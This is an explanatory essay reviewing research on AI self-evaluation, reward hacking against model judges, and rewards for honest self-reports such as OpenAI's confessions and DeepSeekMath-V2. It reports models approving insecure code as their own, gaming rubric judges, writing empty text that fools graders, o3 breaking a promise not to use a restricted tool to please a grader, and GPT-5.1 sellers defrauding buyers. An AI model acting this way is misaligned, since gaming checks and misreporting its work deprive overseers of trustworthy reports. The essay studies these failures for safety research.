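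*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that labeling a text as Claude's raised its scores and labeling it as Gemini's lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini was responding to something like reputation. Anyone who tested only Claude would have mistaken this for self-preference.

### The same action in a different turn

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which parts the user wrote and which parts the model wrote. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this structure to suggest authorship without stating it. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of code and other actions, in three arrangements:

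- A new conversation, in which the user presents the action.
- A later turn of the conversation in which the model took the action.
- The same reply in which the model takes the action.

The models tended to rate actions as safer or more correct when the actions appeared in their own turn of the conversation. In one test, the researchers planted comments in a code repository that led models to write insecure code. A model was five times as likely to approve the insecure change when reviewing it as its own earlier work. In some simulated leaks of confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when judging the leak as its own action.

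The effect was largest for bad work, which makes it worse than general leniency. Given a random code change that worked and a random one that didn't, the judge rated the working one higher 99 percent of the time in a new conversation. This fell to 92 percent when the code appeared in the model's earlier turn and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. When another model had written the code, the figure was 99 percent in all three arrangements. So a developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere may never notice the problem.

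Khullar and colleagues also told the judge explicitly, in a new conversation, who had written the code. A given model's average ratings of insecure code typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the judge, to another model or to nobody. This is hard to reconcile with a judge that protects its own work, because such a judge should change its ratings when told that the work is its own.

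Chae and colleagues' finding that stated authorship matters conflicts less than it seems to with Khullar and colleagues' finding that it hardly does. The effects are similar in size, since a shift of 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the distance from 1 to 7, and half a point out of ten is 5 percent. Chae and colleagues used 4,800 ratings to test whether labels had any effect at all, while Khullar and colleagues compared the effect of labels with the much larger effect of the model's own turn.

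A label can also influence scores more in the story task, because the originality of a set of story elements is a matter of judgment, while a security flaw in code is a fact that a judge can find. Even within the story task, the label shifted originality scores by 0.53 points but shifted scores for coherence, which a judge can check more directly, by only 0.29. Testing both kinds of label on the same work would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

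### Errors a model corrects only when someone else makes them

If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, most models will politely correct the sum. If a model's own reply already begins by stating that the answer is 3, it will often leave the error alone. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and then checking whether the model reached the right answer:

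self-correction blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On school mathematics problems, the 14 models tested answered correctly an average of 88.1 percent of the time after an error in a user's message, and 18.3 percent after the same error in their own reply. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 79 percent on these problems and averaged 64.5 percent across all three sets. The term fits poorly here because the models could usually detect the same errors in a user's message.

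Tsui traces the problem to training. In the examples that developers commonly use to train chat models, the typical reply contains no "wait", "however" or other sign of a change of course. Models are therefore trained on few answers that go wrong and then recover. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without any training. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0 percent.

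Tsui also altered the small Llama model's internal activity, which differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting the activity towards the "user" pattern raised the model's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9 to 31.4 percent, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8 percent. This suggests that the error's position at least partly controls whether the model corrects it.

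In Tsui's tests, models trained to reason step by step had little or no self-correction blind spot. But Khullar and colleagues found that giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce its leniency towards its own actions, so reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the wider problem. Their models were rating finished work, while Tsui's were partway through an answer and could still change it.

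In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim into models' reasoning and asked the models to audit that reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a message from the user, a tool or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 settings, this raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so repetition alone didn't produce the gain. Each setting had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct itself on them.

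The final answers hardly improved, because the models had often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false claim. That is enough when only the answer matters, but a checker that works out the right answer without reporting the fault still lets the faulty work through.

These experiments show a third cause of bad approvals, besides a conflict of interest and a blind spot. A model may be able to see a fault and have no reason to hide it, yet miss it because of how the work is presented. Removing a reward wouldn't help, since none of these experiments rewarded the model for a favourable verdict. A different model might help, but only because it would receive the work from outside, and the original model could get the same benefit in a new conversation.

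### What a fresh context repairs

Khullar and colleagues recommend checking the work in a fresh context because it then no longer appears in the model's own turn. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler, though, and it takes less computation because the model can reuse what it has already computed.

The improvement is less obvious in an ordinary review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude look for the same planted errors as in the two-model comparison, either in the session that produced the documents or in a fresh one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which is high only if a review finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The fresh review scored 28.6 percent and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for the fresh review, but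 that result came from one of the three runs.

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7 percent. In a related test that Song describes, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62 percent, so repeating a review in the same conversation can be worse than doing it once. Because the errors were planted, the test may also have understated the benefit of a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues found that models are most lenient towards work they actually produced.

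A model may fail to correct most of its own errors even when it sees them in a new context. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as outside input. The models corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the kind of problem. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Larger models with clear instructions to look for faults would probably do better, but the models in *Verification Mirage* also judged their answers in a fresh context, and they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

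A fresh context also doesn't change the model's preferences or training. The medical judges favoured their own answers even with no conversation showing who had written each one. Hiding the author's name can't remove a preference for a familiar style, though it should remove the effect of the name itself.

| Study | What it held fixed | What it varied | Which cause it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
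| Chen, Wang and colleagues | The two answers | Whether the author or an outside panel judged them | Better output explains some apparent self-preference |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The judge, the question and the better answer | Whose wrong answer the judge saw | Mostly inability to judge hard questions, with some preference left over |
| Ansari and colleagues | The eight answers | Which model ranked them | Taste, familiar style or favouritism |
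| Chae and colleagues, blind test | The pool of ready-made sentences, with statistical controls for quality and generosity | Whether the selection was the judge's own | No favouritism on average |
| Chae and colleagues, label test | The judge and the selection | "Your own" or "another language model" | Favouritism towards a label, whoever the true author is |
| Khullar and colleagues | The model and the action | The model's own turn or a new conversation | Presentation, mainly for the model's own work |
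| Tsui | The question and the error | The model's reply or the user's message | Presentation for inserted errors, unclear for most natural ones |
| Chen, Su and colleagues | The false claim and the request to audit | Whether the claim also appeared in an outside message | Presentation, for reporting a fault but not for reaching the right answer |
| Song | The reviewing model and the planted errors | One review in the original session or in a fresh one | No clear difference |

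## Does training on an evaluator's reward give a model an interest in passing?

No reward depended on the verdict in the self-checking experiments, but one does when developers train a model on an evaluator's reward. This training makes the model more likely to do whatever the evaluator approved. Whether that gives the model an interest in passing depends partly on what "interest" means and partly on how models behave after training with an evaluator that makes mistakes.

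### How training selects a judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning strengthens attempts that score well, regardless of why they did. If the evaluator gives an attempt a high score by mistake, training strengthens it just as it would a good one. When this raises the reward without improving the work, researchers call it reward hacking.

Suppose a model responds to hard questions in two ways. Nine times in ten it makes an honest attempt, and the judge passes 30 percent of these. One time in ten it produces something polished but wrong, and the judge passes 50 percent of these. In a simple version of the training procedure, each update multiplies the weight of each kind of attempt by e raised to the power of its pass rate. The odds of a polished wrong answer (its probability divided by that of an honest attempt) therefore grow with each update by a factor of

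e^0.5 / e^0.3 = e^0.2 ≈ 1.22.

The odds start at 1 to 9. They reach 1 to 1 after about 11 updates (ln 9 / 0.2) and 9 to 1 after another 11.

Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes on honest attempts, so the 30 percent it passes are exactly the ones that are right. The quality of the work then changes as follows.

| Updates | Polished but wrong | All answers that pass | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that pass | Judge's miss rate |
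|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 32% | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| 11 | 50% | 40% | 15% | 25% | 29% |
| 22 | 90% | 48% | 3% | 45% | 46% |

A developer who watches only the pass rate sees steady progress even as correct answers nearly disappear. The judge doesn't change, but its miss rate rises because the model increasingly makes the errors that this judge tends to miss. A miss rate measured before training can therefore badly understate how much bad work gets through afterwards.

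A blind spot has this effect only if polished wrong answers pass more often than honest attempts. If the judge passed 50 percent of the polished wrong answers and 60 percent of the honest attempts, training would gradually remove the wrong answers. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model can't yet do well. The model also has to produce a polished wrong answer occasionally, because training can't strengthen something that never happens.

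### Incentive, habit or motive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define incentives without reference to anything inside the model. They diagram a decision, the utility it should maximise, and what affects what, then ask what the best possible policy (a rule for choosing a decision from the available information) would do. One of their examples is a program that recommends posts to a user and whose utility is the number of clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, but it can also affect them by manipulating the user's opinions, which the designers don't want. For example, polarising posts might make the user's clicks more predictable. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can influence its utility through another variable.

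A model's answer can affect the judge's verdict by being right or by looking right. If looking right raises the score by itself, the policy that earns the most reward will make use of it. In this sense, the conflict of interest exists as soon as the developer chooses the reward, before any training, just as a mechanic on commission has one under the National Academies' definition, even if honest. A developer can test for this by changing how an answer looks while keeping its content equally good, and checking whether the verdict changes.

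But a real model may learn a policy far worse than the best one, or learn the best one for other reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such incentives, which depend on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something, from an agent's intentions, which depend on why it chose its policy.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained model aims for. On this view, the training procedure uses reward to adjust the model, strengthening whatever processes led to the rewarded action. If a robot's trainer rewards it for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up, which need not involve any thought of reward. Selecting a model for getting reward also doesn't guarantee that it will want reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but few people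 want that above everything else.

By this account, the model in the worked example has only a bad habit. It is like a mechanic whose teacher always praised new starter motors and who would keep fitting them even on a fixed salary. The model would have a conflict of interest only if it reliably preferred getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The way to test this is to make it choose between the two.

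*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of the dispute may be about words. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes its behaviour during learning. Reward is clearly a measure of success during training, but that doesn't settle whether the finished model tries to obtain it.

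This is more plausible for language models than for the robot. They have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their early attempts may involve guessing what the grader will reward. If those attempts score well, training strengthens the tendency to guess. Turner has since accepted this point, although he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that pursues reward above all.

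A third account predicts a model's conduct without first settling its motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* estimates how strongly training favours an internal tendency by considering which actions the tendency would lead to, and how much those actions would help it survive training and influence the deployed model. A fondness for polished prose and a desire for high marks could lead to the same answers, and training on those answers would then favour both equally. Seller-like conduct requires only that the judge's approval selects for it. A researcher can test this by changing what the judge approves of and seeing whether training changes the model's output to match.

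Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a worrying form of this conduct, in which models try to perform well only in ways that someone can check, much as a garage might wash a customer's car but skip the brake fluid.

The motive still matters because, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. A model with a habit of writing polished wrong answers would presumably keep writing them for a new grader with different tastes. A model that tries to please graders would switch as soon as it learned the new grader's tastes, without further practice. The doctors in Beijing did something like this when they stopped prescribing antibiotics to patients who planned to buy them elsewhere.

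### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain, and the reward was the weighted share of items the judge ticked. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different developers marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training.

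Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited items.

If an answer gains credit for ten equally important items and the three panel members unanimously reject four of them, the rate is 40 percent. Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

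The answers from the model trained with the weak judge also got worse. The rising rate doesn't show this by itself, since it could also rise if the model runs out of honest improvements while the judge keeps making mistakes at the same pace. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own scores did not reveal this decline, as they were at or near their highest at the end of training. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end.

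The judges often ticked an item when the answer met only part of the requirement. They also credited claims the answer never stated, or accepted something related to the topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions, so it seems to have had much the same blind spots to a lesser degree. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, so another run might give somewhat different figures. The panel may also share some of the judges' blind spots.

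The strong judge didn't solve the whole problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it didn't. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to whether an answer contained something, and less than 9 percent to whether it was correct or left out something undesirable. The trained model's answers were more complete than the untrained model's, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A better judge can't fix this by applying the same rubric more carefully.

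### Planting a weakness in the judge

Real judges have many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to show that a particular one caused a particular change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known weakness to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the favoured feature.

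Wang and colleagues tested four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format, and praise of the answer within the answer itself. They trained a small Qwen model with each feature on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. This is good evidence for the selection account, because the researchers chose the weakness and the model's behavior changed to match it.

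The model exploited some weaknesses much sooner than others. On the instruction-following tasks, answers containing the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, and the model began to exploit the words at about step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model didn't exploit it until about step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good work, training makes both more common, and the bonus then drives further increases in the feature. They suspect that in the two settings without reward hacking, the model produced the feature too rarely to learn that it raised the reward.

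Training on a reward with a planted weakness can leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the Qwen model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted weakness, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Outputs that win over other judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that showing a finished model's work to a different judge doesn't always catch this kind of failure. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores. They then trained other models on the small judges' scores and had the reference judge score the results.

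Some of the small judges gave scores without reasoning first. Models trained on their scores eventually got close to full marks from their own judge, while their marks from the reference judge fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Other small judges learned to reason before scoring by imitating the reference judge's reasoning, and models trained on their scores did well with both their own judge and the reference judge.

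Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that none did any of the work the user had asked for. The model had instead learned to write text that led judges to rate it highly.

GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training, also preferred these empty outputs. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public test, it chose them over Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90 percent of the time. This put the small Llama model ahead of Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

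The outputs didn't work everywhere. The same model scored 39 percent on Arena-Hard's difficult questions, although a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86 percent. Two other small models trained in the same way did worse on the test. GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might not have made the same mistake.

Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed how differently they worked as sources of reward. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, a small judge that learned to reason without imitating the reference judge scored 85.1, and one of the same size that did imitate its reasoning scored 85.9. Yet models trained on the first judge's scores got high scores only from that judge, while models trained on the second judge's scores also got high scores from the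 reference judge.

The gap between a judge's scores and real quality can also widen without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays and judge its own edits over five rounds of feedback and rewriting. The judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. When the same model judged each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human readers' scores.

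Pan and colleagues found this gap when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The problem was milder with GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a proposer can drift into its checker's blind spots just by revising its work until the checker approves it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

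All these results could come from habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about its grader to test whether the model acts on what it thinks the grader wants. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than just stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

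Both copies then received the same coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during its reinforcement learning.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
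|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies started with the same skills and faced the same task, but had read different things about the grader and the leadership. The late version changed its conduct to suit the grader without any practice at breaking or keeping promises, so the change is hard to explain as a habit. It also can't have followed the grader just because it took the grader's preference as a guide to what OpenAI wanted, since the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite.

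The effect was fairly specific to graders. On neutral choices of coding style, such as between two equivalent ways to write a loop, the late versions sided with the grader more than the early ones did, on average across 14 sets of tasks. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The promise test doesn't meet the strict definition of a model that prefers reward to doing the task, because breaking the promise also gets the task done. A transcript from a late version of o3 comes closer. The user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. In their targeted tests, two versions of o3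 aimed their final action at satisfying the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts.

Training a model to cheat can make it more sensitive to graders. The grader's preference shifted gpt-oss-120b's coding style by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. But a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, with similar training changed far less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, explains that cheating doesn't imply sensitivity to graders, or the reverse. A model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit without considering the grader, and a model that does consider the grader will behave well as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

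The versions of o3 in this study had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. And a model can be wrong about what its grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that it will score well by following every instruction.

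### An interest written in the prompt

A developer can also give a model an interest by writing it into the prompt. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 play both the sellers and the buyers in a credence goods market. The numbers match those in the earlier pricing example, where the big treatment costs 6 and the small one costs 2. The sellers always knew which problem a buyer had, so they could not misdiagnose it by accident.

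The prompts instructed one group of sellers to maximise only their own payoff, a second to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and a third to maximise the total payoff of both. A fourth group received no objective. When nothing prevented cheating, the self-interested sellers always planned to give the small treatment and charge for the big one. The sellers with no objective planned the same thing. Asking for fairness or a high total payoff almost eliminated fraud, although the sellers who cared about fairness still overtreated some buyers.

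The prompts told every agent to find a strategy and plan ahead, and the rules gave each seller a payoff. GPT-5.1 may have treated that payoff as the score to maximise, much as a person would in a board game. So its dishonesty as a seller may not be its default behaviour, and the result is weak evidence about whether its training gave it an interest of any kind.

The buyers didn't keep the sellers honest either. They mostly looked for low prices and ignored the margins, unlike buyers in the standard model. This was clearest in one-round markets where buyers could see which treatment they received. All the buyers went to the sellers with no objective, whose average prices of 7 and 4 made the small treatment more profitable. None went to the self-interested sellers, who charged 9 and 5, earning the same margin on both. In markets that lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers took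 part, but sellers without an instruction to consider the buyer kept cheating.

People can read an interest stated in a prompt, unlike one acquired in training. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran similar markets with human participants, some of whom could choose a language model's objective and have it sell for them. When buyers could see that objective, sellers whose models had to consider the buyer outcompeted those with selfish models, and the market became much more efficient. When buyers couldn't see it, the gains disappeared. What a model has learned about pleasing its judge isn't written where a buyer could check it, and a new prompt won't necessarily remove it.

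### Do the two reasons become one?

Training could teach the proposer to exploit the checker's blind spots. If so, conflict of interest and shared blind spots would become the same problem, because the proposer would be rewarded for every fault the checker tends to miss. The planted weaknesses are the best evidence for this. Before training, the ordinary judge's score gave the model no reason to praise its own answers. Once the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the model learned to praise them.

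A milder version of this can happen even when nobody rewards the model for getting errors past the checker. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) consider a cheap model whose work a stronger model checks. The developer trains the cheap model on corrections of the answers that the checker rejects. Suppose that 10 percent of the answers are wrong and the checker misses 20 percent of those. Training can remove the errors that the checker catches, which are 8 percent of all answers. The other 2 percent never enter the training data as errors. If training removes all the errors that the checker catches, the checker misses every error that remains.

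In this example, the only bad work left is in the blind spot. The amount that gets through hasn't grown, and the model hasn't learned to seek out the blind spot. Rajput and colleagues couldn't confirm this outcome with real models, because their training made the cheap models worse. But in one run, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3 percent while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent, so nobody relying on the checker would have noticed the damage.

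Training could also entrench a false belief that the proposer and the checker share. Suppose Claude and a judge both had the fuel-reserve figures for jets and piston aircraft swapped, and a developer used the judge's reward to train Claude to write the fuel-reserve program. Correct programs would fail and wrong ones would pass, so training would reinforce Claude's mistake. Claude would then believe the wrong figures and also have an incentive, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, to give them. Moore and colleagues' sincerely biased auditors are in a similar position.

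There are also reasons to treat conflicts of interest and blind spots as separate problems. A model in training never learns to exploit many of its evaluator's blind spots, because doing so earns less reward than honest work or because it never finds them. With the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the share of false credit didn't grow during training. A good enough judge may therefore keep the two problems mostly separate, if the rubric covers the right things.

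A checker may also miss more of a model's errors after training simply because the model has improved, since better models seem to make subtler mistakes. Rajput and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check answers from Qwen models of different sizes before any training in their experiment. It missed 12 percent of the smallest model's errors and 55 percent of the errors of a model 28 times as large. Mahmoud and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, because the researchers started from the same model with both judges and the exploitation rate rose only under the weak one.

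The most important difference is what happens when the reward stops. The Beijing doctors changed their prescriptions as soon as the profit disappeared. A model that has learned to write polished wrong answers out of habit will keep writing them after its developer switches the judge off. A model that acts on its beliefs about the judge may change at once, but it may also behave well only while it thinks someone is rewarding good behaviour. The same training run with the same judge could produce either model, and the two could look identical until the judge changes.

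For the same reason, the judge that supplied the reward is a poor choice to check the finished model. Training has had many chances to find the errors that this judge misses. A judge with no part in the training is better, but GPT-4.1 also approved Liu and colleagues' empty outputs, so the new judge must not share the old one's blind spots.

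## Which faults does a separate reward cure, and which need a separate model?

A developer can keep the same model and add a reward for reporting faults in its own work, as OpenAI and DeepSeek have both done. If the model had learned to pass over faults because doing so scored well, the added reward should lead the model to report them. If it can't detect the faults, the reward should make little difference.

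### Confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which it calls a confession. The model answers a user's request and earns a reward for the answer as usual. It then receives a new message requesting a report that lists the answer's requirements, states whether the answer met each one, and mentions any doubts. A judge scores this report only for honesty.

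The model keeps the reward for its answer, whatever it admits. Suppose it has cheated on a coding task and earned 1 point. An honest report earns another point, while a false one earns it only if it fools the judge, which happens half the time. The model then gets 2 points in total if it reports honestly and an average of 1.5 if it lies. If it lost its original point by confessing, it would get only 1 point for honesty and still average 1.5 for lying.

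Barak and colleagues allow for a judge that can be fooled. On a difficult coding task, a model might have a 10 percent chance of passing the tests properly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. Reporting honestly is easier because the model can just show how it cheated, and a judge can check one admitted fault much more easily than search a whole answer for faults. Training favours honest reports as long as the judge accepts them more often than false ones.

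OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks required a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different number of words. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose throughout training and ended near 100 percent.

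This comes close to a direct test of the two reasons for separating proposer and checker. The same model wrote the answer and the confession, with the same knowledge, and the same judge scored both. The main difference was what each was rewarded for. In one example, no second model was needed to find the fault. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure, labelled the sentences in its answer with the required counts anyway, and admitted in its confession that it had missed them.

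But Barak and colleagues also found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction when they had done so out of confusion than when they had done so on purpose. A reward for honesty can't make a model report a fault it hasn't detected.

The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the confession also made the model go through the requirements one at a time, which might have exposed some failures under any reward. It made the judge's job easier, too. A stricter experiment would train another copy of the model to write the same kind of report, but reward it for a favourable one.

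Comparing confessions from before and after training helps a little here, since both followed the same format. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version more often named the requirement it had broken, while the untrained version more often said it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. But confessions seemed to get worse on one test, where the instructions gave the model a reason to fail on purpose by stating that OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent. In most cases where the confession fell short, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was avoiding a high score.

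Confessions also depend on someone asking the right question. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the requirements in the report but not mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

### Grading one's own proofs

DeepSeek built the reward for honesty into the main task. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A checker, called a verifier, gives each proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

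When Shao and colleagues asked the proof writer to prove a statement and assess the proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Lack of skill is not an obvious explanation, because DeepSeek starts each proof writer from a copy of the verifier. But a reward based on the proof's score alone gives the model nothing for admitting a flaw. They therefore changed the reward to

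reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × soundness of its analysis.

Accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the score the model gives itself and the score the verifier gives. The soundness score depends on whether the faults the model describes exist and justify the score it gave itself. If the analysis is sound, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
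|---|---|---|
| Worthless | Worthless | 0.24 |
| Worthless | Correct | 0 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Minor gaps | Correct | 0.50 |
| Correct | Worthless | 0.76 |
| Correct | Correct | 1 |

Whatever the quality of the proof, the model gets the most reward by grading it accurately. It can't do well by writing bad proofs and admitting they are bad, because the reward for that is only 0.24.

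But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which isn't always right. Suppose the model has written a wrong proof, and the verifier gives it full marks with probability p and zero otherwise. Leaving the soundness score aside, the average reward is p for calling the proof correct and 0.24 + 0.52p for admitting that it is worthless. The false claim therefore gets the higher reward when p is above 0.5. If the verifier passes this kind of error 80 percent of the time, the false claim averages 0.80 and the admission 0.66. A reward for honesty therefore works only where the verifier can usually recognise the fault.

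DeepSeek tries to keep the verifier ahead of the proof writer by running the verifier many times on each new proof, checking any faults it reports, and training the next verifier on the results. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely. It can find faults that the verifier catches occasionally, but not those it always misses, for the reason given in Han's model of repeated checks.

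Mathematicians graded the final model's best competition proofs, so the results don't rest on the verifier alone. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. A single model both wrote and checked the proofs, and it could report many of its own faults once training rewarded it for doing so.

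### Rewarding a checker for finding faults

The verifier also had an incentive problem. Its original reward depended on how closely its score for a proof matched human experts' score. If the experts had scored a proof 0, the verifier could earn the full reward by giving it 0 and inventing the faults it reported.

A mechanic paid per repair has a stronger motive to report false faults than the verifier does, because the mechanic gains by finding faults in a sound car, while the verifier would lose reward by failing a correct proof. But when the car or proof does have a fault, neither loses anything by naming the wrong part. Anyone who acts on that report will fix something that wasn't broken and leave the real fault in place.

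Shao and colleagues responded by having experts grade the verifier's criticisms and using these grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the faults the verifier identifies exist and justify the score it gave. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these quality scores, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly, whether or not they are better.

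OpenAI had met the problem of invented faults a year earlier. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that reviews by CriticGPT and by ordinary ChatGPT contained invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than reviews by people. CriticGPT searched through 28 possible reviews of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

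The bonus in effect rewards each reported fault, and raising it made CriticGPT more aggressive and more prone to inventing bugs. But the bonus can't be the original cause of the invented bugs, because ordinary ChatGPT had no such bonus and invented more of them than CriticGPT did. A model can also invent a bug by misreading the code.

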